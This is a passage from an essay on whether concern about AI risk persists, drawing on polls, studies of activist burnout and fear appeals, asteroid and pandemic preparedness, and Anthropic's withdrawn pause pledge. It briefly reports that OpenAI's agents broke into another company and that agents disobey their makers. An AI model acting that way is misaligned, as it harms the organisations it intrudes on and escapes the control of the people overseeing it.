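The break-in by OpenAI's agents was much more direct evidence of misbehaviour, yet its effect is hard to find in the polls. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March 2026, but the increase could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Neither question was about extinction, so people could have become more afraid of a disaster without changing their answers.

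Even after months of news about agents, 52% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Concern about misuse is reasonable, since misuse could also cause a catastrophe. But some of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may have been thinking of terrorists or governments, so evidence that agents disobey their makers would be only partly relevant to their fears.

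The warnings in September may have had more effect than the break-in. About half of respondents to the *Politico* poll believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Those who believed the warnings had some reason to worry more, because company insiders know things that outsiders don't. But they were responding to someone else's judgement of the evidence, and most could not say whether that judgement was based on capability, misbehaviour or a lack of safeguards.

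The link between concern and evidence is least clear for safeguards. In September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Such distrust can be well founded, but people can feel it without knowing whether particular safeguards have failed. METR's May review addressed safeguards more directly. It examined Anthropic's case about one kind of risk and found that case inadequate, but readers would need to follow a technical dispute about surveys and research automation to learn much from the review.

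In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. If companies adopt such standards and outside inspectors confirm that they comply, people should become somewhat less concerned, and pollsters could check by asking YouGov's question again. They should also ask how likely people think extinction is, and why. Otherwise, after a fall to 36%, it would again be unclear whether people had been reassured or had just stopped thinking about it.

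## How people and organisations keep attention on a danger for years

YouGov's polls can't show how long any one person stays concerned. People who have reorganised their lives around a problem provide better evidence, because their friends and colleagues can see whether they are still working on it years later.

### How many people leave

In *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, Savoie (2018) checked whether 38 people he had met about five years earlier, during his first year in effective altruism, were still as involved. All had been involved for at least six months and had done something concrete, such as running a local group or pledging part of their income. Sixteen had given about half of their money or effort, and nine of them still did. Of the 22 who had given about a tenth, eight still did. Most of the people he spoke to had been confident that they would keep going.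 They cut back for various reasons, but many had started a first job, moved to a new city, married or had children. Such changes can leave people with less time for AI risk, but they aren't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

Savoie chose people he had stayed in touch with, so he may have missed some who disappeared completely. He later estimated that most of the people who stopped giving half still gave about a tenth, so only about two of the 16 had left altogether. He also didn't count a change of cause as leaving, so a person who decided that AI was harmless and switched to malaria would have counted as staying.

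Other counts in the same movement gave very different results, partly because some included everyone who did less and others only those who left.

| Group | People | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave about half (Savoie) | 16 | 5 years | 44% cut back |
| People who gave about a tenth (Savoie) | 22 | 5 years | 64% cut back |
| Founding team of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 6.5 years | About 25% no longer highly dedicated |
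| Speakers at a 2014 retreat | 24 | 6 years | 4% left |
| Everyone else at that retreat | 45 | 6 years | 20% left |
| People who answered a 2014 survey of the movement | About 1,500 | 4 years | About 40% apparently missing from the 2018 survey |

Projections over a career depend heavily on which group is used. The people in the first row cut back at about 11% a year, and if that continued, one in ten would still be giving half after 20 years. If the retreat speakers kept leaving at their own rate, 87% would still be involved after 20 years. Neither rate is likely to stay constant, since people seem to leave mostly in their early years. Some also come back, as one member of the founding team did.

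The speakers had friends and often jobs in the movement, which probably helped them stay. But the organisers presumably invited them because they were already committed. Friends and a salary could also keep someone in a field after they had stopped believing in it. For *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members, and those whose values had drifted often mentioned losing touch with the community, competing values and burnout. In a later summary, *A qualitative analysis of value drift in EA*, Jurczyk (2020) adds that members thought value drift was less likely to happen to them than to other members. All these figures predate the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which disgraced one of the movement's largest donors, so they may understate how many people leave after a scandal.

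There is less evidence about people who work on AI safety. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of former participants in a programme that trains researchers in the field. Only 46% of them answered, and of those 72 people, 78% were still working on how to align or control AI. The figure for all participants would be about 36% if everyone who didn't answer had left the field, and about 90% if they had all stayed.

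People can also leave jobs in AI safety without becoming less concerned. Many of these jobs last only a few months, and of 18 participants followed up by one programme, three were unemployed five months later. CNN (2026) describes researchers who left Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2026 with public warnings, including one who wrote that "the world is in peril". Staff turnover figures would not distinguish these people from colleagues who left because they had lost interest.

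### Strain among those who stay

*Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) discusses a survey Greenberg's team ran among people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. According to 80,000 Hours, 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of psychological difficulties. The most common problem was difficulty switching off after work (68%), followed by fear of not being good enough for the job (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety (54%). Fewer people reported depression or hopelessness (29%) and fear of death (22%).

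The survey missed people who had already left, and people with problems may have been keener to answer it. It also can't show that thinking about extinction causes the strain. When the journal *Nature* surveyed about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, and most of them weren't working to prevent a catastrophe. Young, ambitious people on short contracts seem to suffer in much the same way whatever they study. If so, better managers and longer contracts might keep more people in AI safety than anything that addresses their feelings about extinction.

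### Why fear alone rarely lasts

Fear can get people to act, but few can stay afraid for years. In the interview, Greenberg says that vigilance prepares the body for drastic action but harms the body if it never ends. One person in his survey alternated between working frantically and being too burnt out to do much. Therapists who treat people in this field told Rodriguez that such cycles become more common the longer people have worked in it.

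People can also get rid of fear without doing anything about the danger. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed a model of how this happens. In this model, people who hear a frightening message judge how serious the threat is to them and whether there is an effective remedy they could carry out (their efficacy). If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they use a remedy if they have one, and reduce their fear if they see none. According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, they reduce it by distancing themselves emotionally from the risk or by denying it. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung may ring a helpline if he thinks he could quit, or turn the page if he has already failed four times.

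*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from experiments on frightening messages. The experiments ran from 1962 to 2014 and included more than 27,000 people, according to PsyPost (2015). On average, the messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so a typical person who received one was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages worked better when they also assured people that they could do something about the danger, and when they recommended doing something once, such as having a vaccination, rather than something people had to keep doing.

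Tannenbaum and her colleagues found no conditions in which frightening people backfired, which counts against the part of Witte's model that predicts denial. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), a stricter analysis, gives the model more support. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, not just thoughts or intentions. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. But only six studies qualified, so more research could easily change this result.

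In both analyses, fear works best when people have something useful to do. They differ on whether it achieves anything otherwise, probably partly because attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* shows how rarely researchers measure behaviour. Of the 54 articles it reviewed, only one checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal made no difference.

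These experiments usually involve a single message and a short wait, so they can't show how long fear motivates anyone. Still, they suggest one reason concern about AI is hard to sustain. Most people who read a warning about extinction can't see how they could help, and anything they did, such as supporting a campaign, would have to continue for years.

People in Greenberg's survey often said that they became less anxious once they started working on the problem. Witte's model predicts this, though people who stayed anxious may have been more likely to quit and so to miss the survey. Feeling less anxious also doesn't show that the work is useful. Greenberg has a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Before each trip, the friend studies the weather reports and cancels if they look doubtful. This makes him feel safer, but he never finds out that he would have been fine in ordinary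 weather, so he stays afraid. Anna may be doing something similar when she reads every new story about AI. It feels like keeping watch, but it protects nobody. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, such a story only reminds people of a danger they already knew about.

### What people use instead

People who want to keep working on a danger after their fear has faded can rely on routine. Savoie recommends automatic monthly donations, or asking an employer to deduct the money from their pay. He also recommends donor-advised funds, accounts from which money can go only to charities, so that donors who lose interest can't take it back for personal spending. The argument is that people should decide once, when they are thinking carefully about the problem, and not have to decide again whenever they are tired, which is how Ben's monthly payment works.

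Savoie even suggests choosing qualifications that make it harder to take an ordinary job later, such as a degree in development economics instead of economics. This is good advice for someone whose loss of interest would be a mistake. But if someone loses interest because she has learned that the problem is smaller than she thought, the degree makes it harder for her to act on that. Ben's automatic payment has the same drawback.

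The work itself keeps other people going. Greenberg borrows a distinction from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, between "dirty fuel", such as guilt and harsh self-criticism, and "clean fuel", such as curiosity or enthusiasm. Dirty fuel often works, but it makes people miserable and sometimes burns them out. The argument for relying on craft is that it offers satisfaction every week, whereas nobody sees the catastrophe they helped to prevent. A programmer can enjoy finding out why a model gave a strange answer without thinking about extinction. But she may choose problems because they are absorbing, and after five years be working on something that has little to do with the danger.

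A sense of duty doesn't depend on enjoyment, so it can get people through the dull parts. Rodriguez tells herself that she can't help if humanity is doomed anyway or if there is no real danger, but that she can play a part if neither is true. This argument needs little hope but some limit on what the duty demands. One person in the survey complained that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". A night nurse can stop when her shift ends, even though there are always more sick people. People who work on AI risk have to decide for themselves when to stop, and Greenberg points out that even Olympic athletes who care only about winning take days off.

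Colleagues notice when someone stops turning up, make an odd career feel normal, and can take over when someone is exhausted. But worried people can also make each other more worried than the evidence justifies, so friends outside the field are useful as a check.

Routine, craft, duty and friendship can all keep someone working on a danger, but that person still has to recheck the evidence from time to time to know whether the danger is still there. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and he advises people in AI to choose a few sources they trust and ignore the rest. He compares this to keeping every task on a single list that people trust, so they can stop worrying that they have forgotten something.

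Ben could apply the same idea to his estimate. Every March, he could spend a day reading the best recent arguments on both sides, make a new estimate before looking up the old one, and decide whether his payment still makes sense. He wouldn't need to follow the subject for the rest of the year unless something happened that he had listed in advance as a reason for an early review. A researcher at an AI company would need to review more often, perhaps every month. The plan depends on Ben keeping the appointment, which is easier if he has arranged to spend the day with a friend who disagrees with him.

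### The cost of making the danger vivid

Carlsmith believed in the danger without feeling it, and his solution was to bring his feelings into line with his beliefs. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student describes going through something similar. About six months earlier, he had come to feel in his gut that he would die one day, probably long before he wanted to, and that AI might well be the cause. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, put off his exams and ran his university's effective altruism group badly. He also became less interested in helping others and more interested in saving himself, apparently because of the fear.

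He examined his beliefs about AI much more closely as a result, and thinks his opinions on the subject improved slightly, but he judged that this small gain was not worth the harm. He says others may fare better. He has a history of obsessive rumination, he was having other difficulties at the time, and he had always found it easy to act on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain. He also took in his own mortality during the same period, so it is impossible to say how much harm taking in the danger from AI would have done alone.

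Carlsmith replied that what people should feel to see the world accurately and what is good for them to feel in practice are separate questions, and that both matter. That seems right, and it means nobody can recommend the same amount of fear to everyone. The psychiatrist David Burns asks his patients where they would set an imaginary dial that controls how strongly they feel an emotion. Rodriguez finds fear a powerful motive and had suspected that much of it was warranted, but she realised she would turn her fear down a long way, though not to zero. People who never act on their beliefs might have good reason to turn theirs up.

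One doctoral student seems to have eased his fear of AI without changing his mind about the danger. At a dinner in London in 2021, he told an acquaintance that he expected AI to kill him. He was studying machine learning, and nobody in his lab took the idea seriously, which made him feel lonely and a bit crazy. A year later he had given up the doctorate and felt much better, but he still thought AI would probably kill him.

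Whether he had adapted or lost his concern depends on which part of concern we mean. He still thought the danger was as likely as before, but he was no longer distressed by it. We don't know whether his attention, priorities or actions changed. Much of his distress may have come from spending every day among people who dismissed his fears. If so, leaving the lab would have relieved his loneliness without reducing the danger. He may also have stopped thinking about AI and kept repeating an old opinion when asked.

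A person who has adapted should still act on the belief when it matters. In 2022 an AI safety researcher cheerfully told the same acquaintance that nobody in his organisation paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they doubted that they would need one. That choice will cost them money if they are wrong, so it is good evidence that they believed what they said, despite his cheerfulness. It may not be a wise choice, since someone who sees a 30% chance of dying before retirement still has a 70% chance of needing the money. If the former doctoral student planned his savings and career as if there were no danger, it would be fair to say that he had lost most of his concern.

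### Asteroids and pandemics

An organisation can keep working on a danger long after the people who first raised the alarm have calmed down or left. The search for dangerous asteroids is a good example. In July 1994, pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some larger than the Earth, which showed the public unusually clearly what an impact could do. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. In 2005, while that search was still under way, Congress passed a law telling NASA to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020. NASA met the first goal a little late, around 2010.

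NASA missed that second target badly, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of the asteroids it covered. But because the target was a number, everyone could see the shortfall, and astronomers could cite it when they asked for a dedicated space telescope, which NASA is now building. The search can continue even if nobody at NASA feels afraid of asteroids.

Astronomers also have a rule for when to raise the alarm. An international network of observatories issues a warning when an asteroid wider than ten metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It did so in January 2025 for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The estimated chance of an impact in 2032 rose to about 3% in February, and within days further observations had all but ruled it out. This was no embarrassment, because a 3% chance of impact meant a 97% chance that better measurements would eventually rule out a collision.

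Governments prepare for pandemics after an outbreak and then lose interest, a pattern public health experts call a cycle of panic and neglect. The United States handed out much of its emergency stock of protective masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. The budget of its main programme for preparing hospitals for emergencies fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $276 million in 2020. Even COVID-19 did not end the cycle. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not approve it.

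Attention to asteroids has probably lasted longer than attention to pandemics because the search for asteroids is cheap and its results last. Experience of the danger can't explain the difference, since pandemics have killed millions of people within living memory and asteroids have killed almost nobody. An astronomer who works out an asteroid's orbit has usually settled for a century whether it is a threat, whereas masks expire, trained staff retire and viruses change. Officials also have no measure of pandemic preparedness comparable to NASA's estimate that it has found 90% of the largest asteroids, so cuts to preparation have no visible effect until the next outbreak.

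AI looks more like pandemics than asteroids. Researchers have to test every new model because what they learned about the last one may no longer apply. They also can't estimate the total amount of dangerous behaviour in a model, as astronomers can estimate the total number of asteroids, so they can count the tests a model has passed but not what share of its dangerous behaviour they have found. Unlike asteroids, AI makes money for the companies that create the danger, so they have a reason to resist a costly target or choose an easy one.

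### A pledge to pause

People make written commitments so that they will later do what seems right now, even if they no longer feel like it. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from the policy. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported in its headline that the aim was to avoid slowing development, so Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition, not because the danger had passed.

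There is a serious argument for withdrawing the pledge. If one company stops and its rivals don't, the most powerful systems will come from whoever cares least about safety, and the world may be no safer. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and pressure from rivals is the second step of the usual argument for worry. The pledge mattered most in the situation where it would be hardest to keep. Anyone who felt reassured by it in 2023 should have allowed for a good chance that the company would withdraw it before that situation arose.

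A commitment can evidently fade as a feeling does, but more visibly. Anna might not notice for months that she had stopped being afraid, whereas Anthropic had to change a public document, so journalists reported the change within days and critics could object. The new policy also relies on regular reports about risk. METR reviewed the February 2026 report in May and found it inadequate. Like Ben's annual review, regular reports open to outside criticism can keep attention on the danger, but they don't oblige anyone to stop.

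Companies have paused without a pledge, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into another company. But a pledge is meant to make a company stop before anything so alarming has happened, when the only warning may be a worrying test result and most of the staff are calm.

Savoie's advice about donations explains why Anthropic's pledge was weak. Money meant for charity can still be spent on a wedding if it sits in a savings account, but not if it is in a donor-advised fund. A company's own policy is like the savings account, because the company can cancel it. A law or an agreement between rivals would be harder to escape, and an agreement would also address the complaint that stopping alone is pointless. Legislators can repeal a law, but they must do so publicly and persuade a majority.

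### Knowing when to stop

The more firmly people commit to a concern, the more they need a way to end it. Organisations rarely close because they have succeeded. The American charity now called March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio, and turned to birth defects after a vaccine became available in 1955. That was probably a good use of experienced staff, but people whose salaries depend on a danger are not the best judges of whether it is over.

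The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The World Health Organization (WHO) kept teams searching for two more years and offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a confirmed case. Nobody found one, which was strong evidence that the disease was gone because so many people were looking and had a reason to report a case. In 1980 the WHO declared smallpox eradicated. Countries stopped vaccinating people against it, which saved a great deal of money. A small part of the work continues because two laboratories still hold the virus.

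People who worry about AI could likewise write down what would satisfy them. Ben might decide to halve his estimate if independent inspectors could nearly always find the hidden goals that researchers had planted in test models, and if the method kept working on three new generations of more capable systems. He should also write down what would make him raise it.

Legislators sometimes make a law expire after a fixed number of years unless they vote to renew it. This forces them to reconsider the danger, but it is risky for dangers that rarely cause disasters. If a pandemic law had come up for renewal in 2018, nearly a decade after swine flu, many legislators would have seen little reason to spend more. Ending the effort after a thorough search has found nothing, as with smallpox, would be safer than ending it after several years without a disaster.
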